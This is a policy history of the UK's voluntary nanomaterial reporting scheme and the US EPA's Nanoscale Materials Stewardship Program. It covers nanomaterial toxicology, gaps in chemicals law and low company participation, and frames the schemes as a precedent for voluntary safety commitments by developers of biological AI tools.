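# Voluntary Nanomaterial Reporting Schemes and What They Predict for Biological AI Tools

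## What nanomaterials are and why governments asked for information

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). During the 2000s companies put these materials into cosmetics, paints, sporting goods and many other products, and governments had little idea whether they were safe. The UK and US governments asked companies to volunteer what they knew. The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran its Voluntary Reporting Scheme (VRS) from September 2006 to September 2008. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) in January 2008. Few companies answered, and compulsory rules came later.

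The two schemes are of interest again because of biological AI tools, which are AI models that predict or design biological molecules or systems and are trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Developers of these tools have also made voluntary safety commitments, and the nanomaterial schemes are a completed example of two governments relying on companies' goodwill to learn about the hazards of a new technology.

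### Why size changes how a substance behaves

A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, and three gold atoms side by side measure about one nanometre, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Volcanoes, forest fires, sea spray and combustion engines all produce nanoscale particles. Manufacturers make engineered nanomaterials on purpose, to get a property such as strength, low weight or electrical conductivity. GAO sorted them into four types: carbon-based materials, metals and metal oxides, branched polymers known as dendrimers, and composites that combine nanoparticles with each other or with ordinary materials.

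Many definitions of nanomaterials include a condition about behaviour as well as size. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, defines them as materials with a purposely engineered structure that has at least one dimension of about 1 to 100 nanometres and gives the material properties that differ from those of the same material in bulk. There is no single agreed wording, and each reporting scheme set its own limits.

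Properties change with size partly because a smaller particle has a larger share of its substance at the surface, where it can react with whatever touches it. A sphere of diameter d and density ρ has a surface area per unit of mass of 6/(ρd), which rises as the diameter falls. A gram of 30-nanometre spheres therefore has about eight times the surface area of a gram of 250-nanometre spheres of the same substance. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects also influence properties.

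Hansen and colleagues recount rat experiments from 1990 in which 30-nanometre particles of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and 20-nanometre particles of aluminium oxide caused striking lung inflammation compared with particles of 250 and 500 nanometres. In 1992 Oberdörster and co-workers reported that surface area was a better guide than mass to the harm in rats, and that the particles' crystal structure mattered too. In 1995 Heinrich and co-workers found more malignant lung tumours in rats that had breathed nano-sized titanium dioxide over a long period. But two later studies, from 2006 and 2007, tested titanium dioxide, silica and other particles in rats and found no correlation between surface area and the biological response. The disagreement mattered to regulators because setting exposure limits by weight requires weight to be at least a rough guide to harm.

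Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, worried people because they are shaped like asbestos fibres. In 2004 Lam and co-workers exposed mice to several kinds of single-walled nanotube and found inflammation and granulomas (clumps of immune cells) in the lungs, with more damage at higher doses. The same year, Warheit and co-workers found granulomas in rats but no relation to dose. Clearer evidence came only in 2008, when Poland and co-workers put four kinds of multi-walled nanotube into the body cavity of mice, using its lining as a stand-in for the lining of the chest. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas much like those from long asbestos fibres. Short ones caused no significant inflammation after a day and no giant cells, which form in reaction to foreign matter, after a week.

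Most of the nanotube studies delivered the material straight into the windpipe or body cavity, bypassing the defences of the nose and throat, and toxicologists had long questioned how well such results apply to inhalation. But a 90-day inhalation study by Ma-Hock and co-workers in 2009 also found granulomatous inflammation, which increased with concentration. The large effect of length is a problem for regulators because the name "carbon nanotube" on a form does not specify length.

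### What regulators did not know

The best-known early call for action was *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report that the Royal Society (the UK's national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote jointly and published on 29 July 2004. The academies expected large benefits from nanotechnology, but they had health and environmental concerns about one small area, nanoparticles, where they saw an immediate need for research. They also made recommendations on regulating exposure.

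The academies' recommendations to industry partly anticipated the later reporting schemes. They recommended that companies publish their methods for testing products containing nanoparticles and show how those methods allowed for the possibility that small particles behave differently from large ones. They expected little exposure from nanoparticles fixed inside a composite but wanted that assumption tested. Because the ways of fixing particles in place were often trade secrets, they asked companies themselves to assess how much material might escape over a product's life and to give the results to regulators.

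According to GAO, risk depends on both how toxic a substance is and how much of it reaches people or the environment. To judge the risk from nanomaterials, regulators therefore needed to know which ones were on the market, how much of each companies made, where the material went and how it affected living things. In the mid-2000s, they had too little information on all of these.

Existing product lists were of limited help. In March 2006 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, opened an online inventory of consumer products that reportedly contained nanomaterials. It started with 212 products and held 580 in 2007. Entries gave each product's name, maker, country of origin and a short description, but not the number of units sold or the mass of nanomaterial in each. Hansen and colleagues point out that only the producers had those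 figures and that they rarely released them.

Estimates of production were worse. One source put world output of nanotubes at about 900 tonnes in 2003, and the consulting firm Cientifica put nanotubes and fibres together at 65 tonnes in 2006. Output may have fallen, or the two sources may have counted different things, but a fourteenfold drop between the estimates, for a product that everyone believed to be growing fast, suggests that nobody had a reliable number. Carbon materials were among the better documented, and Hansen and colleagues thought that even less was known about quantum dots, nanoscale metals and materials with nanostructured surfaces.

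It was also unclear what tests to ask for. When Defra consulted on its proposed scheme in 2006, it asked whether existing test methods suited nanoscale materials. In response, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) wrote that it was still unclear what information anyone would need to determine the risks. They thought research into how nanoparticles interact with the body and the environment would answer this "in a way that the VRS will not", and they were disappointed that the government had no directed research programme nearly two years after their report. In 2010, GAO still found that researchers could not validly compare some older studies with newer ones, that research had concentrated on certain materials at the expense of others, and that scientists lacked tools for some of the necessary work.

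### Chemicals law and particle size

In the US, EPA could already demand information and tests on chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). EPA keeps an inventory of substances already in US commerce. Unless an exemption applies, a company that wants to make or import a substance not on the inventory must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and EPA reviews the notice. Companies don't have to submit this notice for listed substances.

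TSCA defines a chemical substance as one "of a particular molecular identity", and EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains how the agency used that phrase to decide whether two materials were the same substance. Molecular identity depends on the number and types of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Ethane and propane are different substances because their molecules have different numbers of atoms. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but EPA treats them as different because their atoms form different lattices. Particle size does not affect molecular identity, because EPA regarded a particle as a collection of identical molecules, and a smaller collection of the same molecules was still the same chemical.

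EPA counted two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, anatase and brookite, as separate substances, so the inventory did track crystal structure, one of the features that Oberdörster and co-workers had linked to toxicity. But a manufacturer who switched from coarse anatase to 30-nanometre anatase did not have to file a new notice with EPA, even though the 1990 experiments had singled out size. EPA acknowledged that the coarse and 30-nanometre forms might differ in their physical and chemical properties but still considered them the same substance.

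EPA said that carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (closed cages of carbon atoms) might have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity. If so, they would be new chemicals, and their makers would have to notify EPA. But once EPA had put a substance on the inventory, the listing covered every particle size.

EPA's paper described existing practice and was not a binding rule, so the gap it described was already there when Defra and EPA were planning their schemes. Critics attacked the paper at once. *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, on the trade news site analytica-world, reported the view of J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official who advised the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. He argued that this approach and the weaknesses of the law left EPA unable to identify which substances were nanomaterials, let alone whether they were hazardous. He wanted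 the agency to use a separate TSCA power that covers new uses of existing chemicals.

EPA had some reason for its position. The statute uses the words "molecular identity," and counting particle sizes as separate chemicals would have invited a legal challenge. EPA's web page *Nanotechnology under the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains that the agency can also require companies to report or develop information on chemicals already on the market. But EPA did not automatically receive information about nanoscale forms of listed chemicals, so officials had to either require it or ask for it.

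Weight thresholds were a further weakness, since chemicals rules often apply only above a certain tonnage. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised Defra to set any reporting threshold below the usual one for chemical testing, because a given mass of nanoparticles has much more surface area than the same mass of larger particles.

### The case for asking before requiring

Soft law, as used here, means rules or expectations that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. Lawyers dispute the boundaries of the term. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) uses it as shorthand for nonbinding norms and the techniques for putting them into practice. The paper cites a classification by Meili and Widmer that divides the nanotechnology examples into reporting schemes, risk management systems, codes of conduct and guidelines.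 In a voluntary reporting scheme, a government publishes a list of the information it would like, and companies can legally choose not to send it.

One argument for this approach is speed, since a department can issue a request without a new statute or formal rulemaking. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering called the VRS a reasonable way of "gaining information quickly" on materials already in production, if industry took part.

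Voluntary requests also appealed to governments because they were flexible. Abbott and colleagues explain that nanotechnology was hard to regulate in the usual way because it covered many different materials and uses, had no agreed definition, and constantly led to new products. An agency that wrote a binding rule early risked fixing the wrong definition in law. Officials can rewrite a request much more easily, and the academies relied on this when they advised Defra to skip a pilot phase and correct the scheme at its regular reviews.

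The argument that probably mattered most to the agencies was that they should learn before they legislated. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, the web page that introduced the US scheme, gave the scheme's purpose as a "firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions". Defra likewise spoke of moving towards evidence-based controls. There was also a legal reason. Abbott and colleagues note that a regulator would struggle to assemble evidence that nanotechnology as such poses unacceptable risks, because the materials differ so much from one another. Officials needed evidence to justify strong rules, but had few ways of getting it without those rules. A voluntary scheme looked like a way to collect it.

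In 2007 a coalition of campaign groups led by the International Center for Technology Assessment called instead for a separate, compulsory regime for nanomaterials, on the precautionary principle that regulators should act before they have proof of harm. The academies backed the VRS but told Defra to make it compulsory "without delay" if participation was poor, and they did not accept it as a substitute for research. That condition matters because the argument from learning assumes that companies hold useful safety data and will share it. If either assumption was wrong, the scheme would take two years and still leave the government without the evidence for a rule.

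### Participation, coverage and content

At different points, the academies' response to Defra also identifies three ways a voluntary scheme can disappoint. Companies might not take part, those that do might report an unrepresentative selection of materials, and the information might not be what anyone needs to judge risk. Every programme in the following sections is assessed on these three points.

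Participation is the number of companies or other organisations that made a submission. It is the easiest figure to obtain but also the easiest to misread, because it means little without an estimate of how many could have responded. For nanomaterials, such estimates are rough. An industry database in 2010 listed about 2,000 nanotechnology-focused companies worldwide, including around 1,100 in the US and 670 headquartered in the European Union, but a company can work in nanotechnology without making any material that a regulator would ask about.

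Coverage is the share of materials in scope that a scheme reached. The number of participating companies is a poor substitute, because one large manufacturer may report dozens of materials while fifty small ones report one each. Calculating coverage requires a count of all the materials in scope. If a government sets up a scheme because it lacks that count, the scheme can't supply it, so the count has to come from an outside source, such as a compulsory register or an independent survey.

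Content refers to what the submissions contained. A file that gives a material's name, particle size and annual tonnage helps a regulator estimate exposure but not toxicity. A toxicity study on one batch of nanotubes may be of little use if nobody recorded their length. For this reason, the academies asked Defra to collect data on the range of particle sizes and shapes and on the methods behind any safety test, and to make sure that data from different companies were comparable. They also asked how Defra planned to analyse the data, which the consultation document had not made clear.

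## The UK Voluntary Reporting Scheme, 2006 to 2008

Before Defra asked companies to volunteer information, it tried to gather some from public sources. In the summer of 2005 it paid the Central Science Laboratory, a government laboratory, about £39,000 to spend three months finding out who was making and using nanomaterials in the UK. The researchers searched trade directories, company websites and product literature, emailed surveys and spoke to some of the firms. Defra's *A scoping study into the manufacture and use of nanomaterials* largely compiled what companies had chosen to publish. No law required firms to disclose that they used nanomaterials, and the researchers often could not learn what a material was for, how much of it a firm made or whether it came from abroad. They suspected that companies were guarding trade secrets, or worried that regulators would interfere with their research.

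The researchers did put together a rough picture of the industry. They could identify only a "handful" of UK manufacturers, which mainly made metals and metal oxides, along with some carbon nanotubes and quantum dots. They knew of no UK maker of fullerenes. Many university departments and private companies had developed ways of making nanomaterials, though often only in experimental quantities, and other companies used nanomaterials in paints, cosmetics, catalysts and plastics. The researchers strongly recommended a register of all nanomaterials made, processed, imported or used in the UK. They would accept either a voluntary register run by industry or a central one run by the government, as long as only regulators could see the commercially sensitive entries.

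### How the scheme worked

Defra chose a voluntary scheme but ran it itself. It published a proposal on 31 March 2006 and took comments for 12 weeks. In August it settled the design and issued a summary of the comments with its replies (Defra, 2006). The scheme opened on 22 September 2006.

Defra asked for information on free engineered nanoscale materials with two or more dimensions up to 200 nanometres. "Free" meant not fixed in a solid matrix. Particles in a liquid counted as free, so a sunscreen could be in scope. Nanotubes embedded in a tennis racket were out of scope unless they might come loose during the racket's life. The size rule covered particles, which are small in all three dimensions, and nanotubes, which are small in two, but excluded thin films, which are small in only one. Some respondents to the consultation had asked for films to be excluded, while others had wanted them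 included because they can break into smaller pieces during use or disposal.

The limit of 200 nanometres was twice the usual one. Defra accepted that unusual behaviour can occur above 100 nanometres, and one respondent had argued against any size limit because such effects could appear even at 1,000. The higher limit was scientifically defensible, but a company used to the 100-nanometre limit could be in scope without realising it. Defra also said it would welcome data on materials outside the limit if they shed light on possible risks.

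The scheme set no minimum tonnage. The academies had suggested a threshold below the one for ordinary chemical testing, but most respondents wanted none, because quantity is only one influence on risk and even a low threshold would exclude many research organisations. They also said, correctly, that submissions were unlikely to overwhelm the government. Defra first planned to focus on companies that made, imported or used nanomaterials commercially. After the consultation, it added universities and research organisations, and it welcomed data from firms that handled nanomaterials as waste.

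Participants could fill in Defra's data sheet electronically, post it or hand it over in person. They could also send a form they had already prepared for another government. The sheet was long, and one respondent warned that this might put companies off and suggested separating core data from data that was merely desirable. Defra replied that the list was indicative, that it did not expect anyone to complete every field, and that it would welcome any they did complete. It asked participants to describe their test methods and to say where they held data they did not want to disclose. It sought only existing data and did not ask anyone to carry out new animal tests.

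Defra promised to keep submissions confidential unless the owner agreed to their release. If someone requested the information under freedom-of-information law, Defra would consult the company that had supplied it. A trade association could submit data for its members. Defra would publish quarterly updates describing the submissions in general terms so that the public could follow progress. Government scientists and expert advisory committees would analyse the data, and Defra would review the scheme every six months over its two-year life. Some respondents thought two years was too long for collecting data that already existed. A few months would have been enough for that, but Defra kept to two years so that newcomers could join and companies could add to their submissions as they learned more.

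Almost all of these choices made reporting easier or less risky, but Defra gave companies little incentive to report. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had suggested publishing a list of participating companies, so that customers, retailers and investors could see who was behaving responsibly. Defra did not take up the idea in its response. It promised participants regular feedback, but companies that submitted nothing could also read the quarterly updates.

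Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, said in the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme* that paperwork should not deter innovation because the scheme was voluntary and its format loose. Michael Pitkethly, chairman of the Nanotechnologies Industries Association, called the scheme a very important step towards appropriate controls, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. In the same article, Lord Rooker, the minister responsible, said it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved".

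### Warnings before the launch

Defra had sent its consultation to over 120 organisations and received 37 replies. Industry and trade associations sent 15 of these, civil society groups eight and academics six. Most respondents supported the scheme. Only four of the 36 respondents that Defra named were individual companies (BASF, Ionbond, Pilkington and Tetronics R&D). The other 11 industry replies came from trade bodies such as the Chemical Industries Association and the British Coatings Federation. These bodies could speak for the industry, but they generally did not hold the toxicity studies and production figures that Defra wanted.

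Many respondents said the scheme would work only if industry took part fully, and some therefore wanted it to be compulsory from the start. Several, commenting on Defra's assessment of costs and benefits, argued that compulsion was the best way to get enough information and would cost very little extra. Civil society groups objected to the whole approach. They thought the government was doing little to manage risks while it gathered evidence, and wanted it to prevent releases of free nanomaterials into the environment until it could assess them. The academies had made their support conditional on a quick move to compulsion if few companies joined.

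Industry worried about disclosing commercial information. Many respondents raised the protection of intellectual property and said companies would be very unlikely to submit anything that might put them at a disadvantage if it became public. Two respondents worried instead that companies would use commercial sensitivity as an excuse to choose which data to send. Both concerns were reasonable, and Defra could not fully satisfy one side without disappointing the other. Its promise of confidentiality reassured companies but made it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the data.

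### Did Defra need evidence before it could require reporting?

Defra told those who wanted compulsory reporting that it did not yet have "sufficient evidence on which to justify a mandatory reporting scheme". It said it would act as rapidly as possible if it became clear during the two years that additional controls were needed.

Defra's reasoning looks circular, because it needed evidence to make reporting compulsory and was relying on voluntary reports for part of that evidence. In the same document, Defra said that very little evidence existed on the risks of engineered nanomaterials and that the VRS was meant to help supply it.

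Defra had a partial answer. It described the scheme as support for its research programme, which was meant to supply most of the evidence and could turn up reasons for regulation even if no company reported. This broke the circle for evidence on hazard, because a university can buy nanotubes and test them on mice without the manufacturer's help. But laboratory tests cannot show which UK firms make those nanotubes, how many tonnes they sell or which products contain them. The 2005 researchers had tried to find this out from public sources and had largely failed. The circle remained for evidence on production and use, because companies were the only good source.

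Defra's reply also treated a duty to report as though it were a restriction on the material. A government needs evidence that a substance is dangerous to ban it, but to make companies declare what they produce, it arguably needs to show only that it lacks the information and has good reason to want it. Defra had shown that it lacked the information by describing how little anyone knew, and the animal studies available by 2006 were fairly strong evidence that it had good reason to want it.

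There was a real case for starting with a voluntary scheme. Steve Morgan, Defra's nanotechnology policy adviser, told an industry audience that measures without evidence of risk behind them could be overly burdensome, difficult to regulate and open to challenge, according to Warburton in the environmental trade press. He was talking about regulation in general, and a reporting duty is one of its milder forms, but it still needs a legal definition of who must report. Defra had found the definition difficult even for a voluntary scheme, and a company can contest a definition in court once breaking the rule is an offence. The difficulty of defining who must report would have been a better argument for starting with a voluntary scheme than the lack of evidence was, but only for a year or so, until Defra had seen how its definition worked in practice.

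The academies proposed that poor participation should trigger a change of policy, but Defra said it would act if it found that additional controls were needed, which required evidence. On participation, it said only that the six-monthly reviews would be critical to the scheme's future and that it should not pre-empt them. It never set a number of submissions below which it would legislate. A manager deciding in late 2006 whether to spend staff time on the form therefore had no particular reason to think that ignoring it would lead to a compulsory scheme.

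### Thirteen submissions

Lynn Bergeson, a US lawyer who specialises in chemicals regulation, followed Defra's quarterly reports. Her *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) recorded that Defra had received six submissions six months after the launch, four from industry and two from academia. Defra had contacted industry groups and individual companies, and it believed that several more submissions were on the way. By its fourth report, in September 2007, it had received three more, for a total of nine, but none of them in the latest quarter.

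| Defra report | Total | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, April 2007 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth, September 2007 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Fifth, December 2007 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Sixth, May 2008 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Government's final figure, June 2009 | 13 | no breakdown | no breakdown |

The scheme received no new submissions over three consecutive reports, then gained four after May 2008. The final total of 13 comes from the UK Government (2009), in a response to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised on environmental policy. The 12-week consultation about the scheme had drawn nearly three times as many replies as the scheme drew submissions in two years. The comparison is a little unfair, since writing a letter of opinion takes much less work than assembling a data file, and campaign groups had no data to send. Still, organisations with an interest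 in nanomaterials clearly knew that the scheme existed.

It is harder to say what share of possible participants the 13 submissions represent. If the UK had only a handful of manufacturers, as the 2005 researchers thought, a dozen submissions might have covered many of them. But Defra had also invited importers, users, universities and waste handlers, which nobody had counted, and with no minimum tonnage almost any laboratory that worked with nanoparticles could have taken part. By May 2008 only two submissions had come from academia, which is very few given how many university departments the 2005 researchers had found working on nanomaterials. The academies had expected academic groups to be happy to contribute. Commercial secrecy is unlikely to explain why so few did, since university researchers usually publish their results. They probably saw no reason to report their work on a government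 form when they could publish it in a paper.

The VRS's coverage cannot be calculated without a count of the materials in scope, and the published totals do not show how many materials each submission dealt with.

### Why companies held back, and what Defra tried

When Defra asked industry in early 2007 why so few had reported, companies mentioned uncertainty about the scheme's scope, a lack of resources and confidentiality. These explanations deserve some caution, because companies were explaining their own inaction to a regulator, and a firm that saw no benefit in reporting was unlikely to say so. But each fits something in the scheme's design. The 200-nanometre limit and the definition of "free" took some working out. The form was long, and a small company might have had nobody to fill it in. The complaint about confidentiality is the most revealing, because companies raised it even though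 Defra had already promised to keep submissions confidential. If someone made a freedom-of-information request, Defra could guarantee only that it would consult the company first, not that the data would stay private. Even complete secrecy towards competitors would not have reassured a firm that was mainly worried about what the regulator itself might do with the data.

In late July 2007 the Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances, an expert panel that advised the government, reported on its review of the scheme. According to *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007), the committee thought that better guidance would raise participation and improve the quality and relevance of the data. It wanted Defra to explain the scheme's purpose more clearly and to be more explicit about the data it wanted. The committee thought companies had not understood the request, and gave little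 weight to the possibility that they had understood it and decided not to answer. Defra accepted the recommendations, and said that when the scheme ended in September 2008 it would evaluate the results and consider alternatives, including compulsory submissions if necessary.

In the autumn of 2007 Defra expected to publish the new guidance shortly. By December it was aiming for early February, along with a letter to companies and researchers restating the strategic importance of the scheme (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra released the guidance on 12 March 2008, more than seven months after the committee's review and with about six months of the scheme left. It supplemented the original guidance. One chapter explained the reasons for the scheme and the benefits of taking part, and another listed the physical, chemical, toxicological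 and ecotoxicological data to include. This list went some way towards the shorter core list that a respondent had suggested in 2006, before the scheme opened.

Two months after Defra published a document meant to clarify the scheme's objectives and data requirements, the sixth quarterly report, on 19 May 2008, recorded no new submissions. Technology Law Source, a law blog, noted that Defra was still recommending that the objectives and requirements be "more clearly articulated". The blog also mentioned fears that the US scheme, which had opened that January, would fare similarly, but said it was too early to judge.

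Defra and the Technology Strategy Board, a government body that funded business innovation, then paid for a telephone survey of selected companies and researchers, to run from May to August 2008. The interviewers were to find out what these organisations were doing with nanomaterials and offer telephone advice or a site visit to anyone who wanted to submit data (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Defra promised to keep the answers confidential unless their owners agreed otherwise.

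The survey was better than the form for finding out who was in the industry, because Defra chose whom to approach and a phone call takes little of a company's time. Defra still needed the survey 20 months after the launch, which shows how little the scheme had revealed about who was working with nanomaterials in the UK. The four late submissions came after the new guidance and during or after the period planned for the survey, so the guidance, the survey or the approaching deadline may have helped. Even if all four were due to the extra effort, that is a small number given the direct calls, free advice and offer of site visits.

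### What the submissions contained

Defra treated submissions as confidential, so the public record consists mostly of counts. The advisory committee reviewed the scheme when nine submissions were in and saw a need to improve the quality and relevance of the data as well as the number of submissions. It also asked Defra to spell out which data it wanted, which it would have had little reason to do if companies had sent full toxicity files. Defra had told participants that data in any field was welcome and that they need not generate new data, so a company with no toxicity studies could take part in good faith and leave the hazard sections empty.

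The government's 2009 response to the Royal Commission summarised what ministers knew about particular materials, but its summaries for nanosilver and carbon nanotubes did not draw on the reporting scheme. For nanosilver, which manufacturers use to kill microbes, the government cited the Woodrow Wilson Center's public inventory, which then listed 235 products worldwide. For carbon nanotubes, it cited the 2008 University of Edinburgh experiments on mice by Poland and co-workers, and advice that Defra had sought from Cambridge University on nanotubes in consumer products. The Cambridge researchers thought that existing products probably posed no serious danger to consumers but saw a need for more work, and Defra had since commissioned research on exposure over a nanotube product's life. Confidentiality might explain why the summaries gave no details from the scheme, but the government could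 still have said whether industry's reports supported or contradicted the research. Most likely, the submissions had little to add.

The government said the scheme's aims were to learn how UK companies used nanomaterials and what properties the materials had. It could not learn much about use from 13 responses of unknown coverage. Learning about properties depended on how much test data companies held, which the VRS could not establish because an empty field might mean that a company had no data or that it preferred not to send them. Defra had asked participants to say which, but it had no way of asking companies that did not take part.

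### After the scheme closed

The Royal Commission published its report on nanomaterials, *Novel Materials in the Environment*, in November 2008, two months after the VRS closed. It recommended that Defra make nanomaterial reporting mandatory. It also wanted companies to be legally required to tell the authorities as soon as they reasonably suspected that a material posed a risk to people or the environment. Companies that complied would receive some immunity from criminal liability if problems came to light later. The Commission also suggested a simple checklist as part of an early warning system.

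The proposed duty to report suspicions addressed a weakness in the VRS that a better reporting form could not have fixed. A company that discovered something alarming about its own product had the most reason to withhold it, because reporting it could lead to restrictions or lawsuits. A voluntary scheme therefore tends to miss the information that regulators most need. The Commission's proposal would have made it an offence to withhold such suspicions, while also reducing the risks of reporting them.

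Ministers replied in June 2009. They agreed that early access to such information would be very useful, but said the UK Government had "carefully considered" the duty and did not think new legislation was the right way forward. The Government gave no reason, saying only that it would explore other ways to get early information through existing networks. It gave a fuller answer on immunity, saying that a company that obeyed safety law might have a defence if prosecuted, but that the law gave it no immunity for having reported a risk and that enforcement authorities would decide whether to prosecute.

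The government compromised on mandatory reporting. It accepted that it needed more information and proposed a revised VRS, which might ask who manufactured and imported nanomaterials, in what quantities, and how industry used them. This list was much shorter than the 2006 one, included nothing on toxicity, and resembled the register that the 2005 researchers had recommended. Companies could have answered these questions from their sales records, without a laboratory, so the revised scheme would have removed the resource problem they had complained about. It would have done little about secrecy, since customers, quantities and uses are among the things manufacturers most want to hide from rivals.

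The government had not decided whether the new scheme would be voluntary or compulsory. If it began with a voluntary one and industry did not respond, it would "re-assess its consideration of a mandatory scheme". In 2007 Defra had similarly listed compulsory submissions among the options for the end of the VRS. Industry had now had two years to respond, and the government was offering a second voluntary round on much the same terms, still with no date or number that would trigger compulsory reporting. Ministers had a reason for caution. They expected the EU to adapt REACH, its chemicals law, to nanomaterials and perhaps to add a reporting requirement, and they wanted any UK scheme to prepare companies for that without burdening them twice.

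The government published its nanotechnology strategy on 18 March 2010, after a consultation in the second half of 2009. *UK launches nanotechnology strategy* (Nanowerk, 2010) lists its key actions, which included a new public website, new coordinating groups and a promise to "explore a new industry reporting scheme" that would cover products containing nanomaterials as well as the materials themselves. The scope was wider than in June 2009, but the commitment was weaker, because the government had then said it would work out how to introduce a scheme. Three and a half years after the VRS opened, the UK had no compulsory nanomaterial register of its own, and the government had set no date for creating one.

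## The US Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, 2008 to 2010

EPA began planning a voluntary programme in May 2005, more than a year before Defra's scheme opened, and launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP) on 28 January 2008. By then the UK scheme had received nine submissions in 16 months. EPA later wrote that other countries' experience had shown the need for confidentiality, outreach and deadlines, and it gave all three more attention than Defra had. EPA also hinted that rules would follow if few companies responded. The NMSP drew a little over twice as many participants as the UK scheme, from a much larger industry, and collected very little information on hazard.

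### Planning, 2005 to 2007

In May 2005 EPA announced a public meeting on whether to set up a voluntary programme for nanoscale materials made from chemicals already on the TSCA inventory. Bergeson noted that EPA handled new chemicals separately, through notices that TSCA already required.

After the meeting, EPA consulted the National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee (NPPTAC), a panel of outside advisers. One member, Richard Denison, was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group that later criticised the programme. The committee sent its proposal to the head of EPA on 22 November 2005. According to *Nanoscale Materials and TSCA* (Bergeson, 2006), the voluntary framework was intended to complement the compulsory notices for new chemicals.

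The committee also proposed criteria for success, which EPA summarised in its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). They were the rate of participation, the amount and quality of the information, the adequacy of companies' existing precautions, and the lessons EPA could draw, including which characteristics of nanoscale substances matter for assessing risk and whether any rules needed to change. None of the criteria in EPA's summary includes a number, so it was unclear what turnout would count as a failure.

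The committee's September 2005 working draft, NPPTAC (2005), also discussed possible regulatory action alongside a voluntary pilot. According to Denison, in *Nano Confessions*, a post on the Environmental Defense Fund's blog, advisers urged EPA to start the voluntary programme only if it developed compulsory reporting rules at the same time, and to limit the basic part to six months. Denison is not a neutral source, but EPA's launch notice partly supports his account. In it, EPA noted that a commenter had cited the committee's recommendation to begin using TSCA's information-gathering powers alongside any voluntary scheme. EPA replied that it would "continue to consider, as appropriate" the timing and use of its authority.

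EPA took more than two years to turn the proposal into a programme. It held expert consultations on risk management in October 2006 and on how to describe nanomaterials in September 2007. At the 2007 consultation, several panellists thought nearly every property was somewhat important. Some wanted EPA to collect as much data as it could, while others wanted it to concentrate on the properties most likely to cause harm, because tests cost money. EPA published draft documents in July 2007 and held a public meeting on them in August. It also needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal requests for information, which required another round of public comment.

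EPA launched the program more than two and a half years after its first notice, even though voluntary schemes are supposed to be quick to set up. A binding rule would probably have taken longer, but EPA could have spent that time drafting one.

### The Basic Program and the In-Depth Program

In the Basic Program, EPA asked manufacturers, importers, processors and users of engineered nanoscale materials, as well as researchers, to send information they already had or could reasonably obtain. It asked about each material's physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and about risk management precautions such as ventilation or protective clothing. Participants could use an optional 16-page form, modelled on the notice for new chemicals, or send data in any format. They did not have to complete every field or run any tests.

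EPA set a six-month target, ending on 28 July 2008, after commenters warned that participants in voluntary programmes often wait until the end. It said the data it received by then would be "a factor" in deciding whether to use its powers to require information. Defra had never linked a date to possible compulsion in this way. But EPA did not say how many submissions would be enough, and it continued to accept them after the deadline.

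The In-Depth Program was for companies willing to pay for new tests. A company or group of companies would choose a representative material, then review the existing data and agree on a test plan with EPA. The plan could cover physical properties, toxicity, environmental behaviour and the effectiveness of protective equipment. EPA expected some of the tests to continue beyond the programme's two years.

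EPA estimated an average of 154 hours for each Basic response, about four working weeks for one person, and 2,500 hours for each In-Depth response, more than a year's work. It based these estimates on 240 Basic responses and 15 In-Depth ones.

EPA treated confidential data as if companies had submitted it under TSCA, which gave the data stronger protection than Defra had offered. EPA also listed participants on its website unless they objected, which the academies had proposed to Defra without success.

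To recruit participants, EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, phone calls and meetings, and its staff gave presentations at more than 30 conferences and other events. It also discussed the programme with other federal agencies, hoping they would encourage researchers to take part.

### The legal risk of taking part

Some companies had reason to stay out because a submission might show that they were already breaking the law, and EPA's outreach could not remove that risk.

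*US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), which the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients within days of the launch, explained how a voluntary submission could expose a violation. A company might sell a nanomaterial that it believes is already on the TSCA inventory and describe it on EPA's form, and EPA's chemists might then decide that its molecular identity is new. In that case, the company should have filed a notice before it began commercial manufacture, and its submission would be evidence that it had not. EPA could impose substantial penalties and, in some cases, stop production and seize products that customers had already bought.

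The lawyers listed other violations that a submission could expose. A company might have outgrown the exemption for research quantities without noticing, or its account of working conditions might reveal a breach of workplace safety rules. TSCA also required companies to report promptly any information suggesting that a chemical might present a substantial risk, so a company that had withheld an alarming toxicity study could incriminate itself by sending it to the NMSP.

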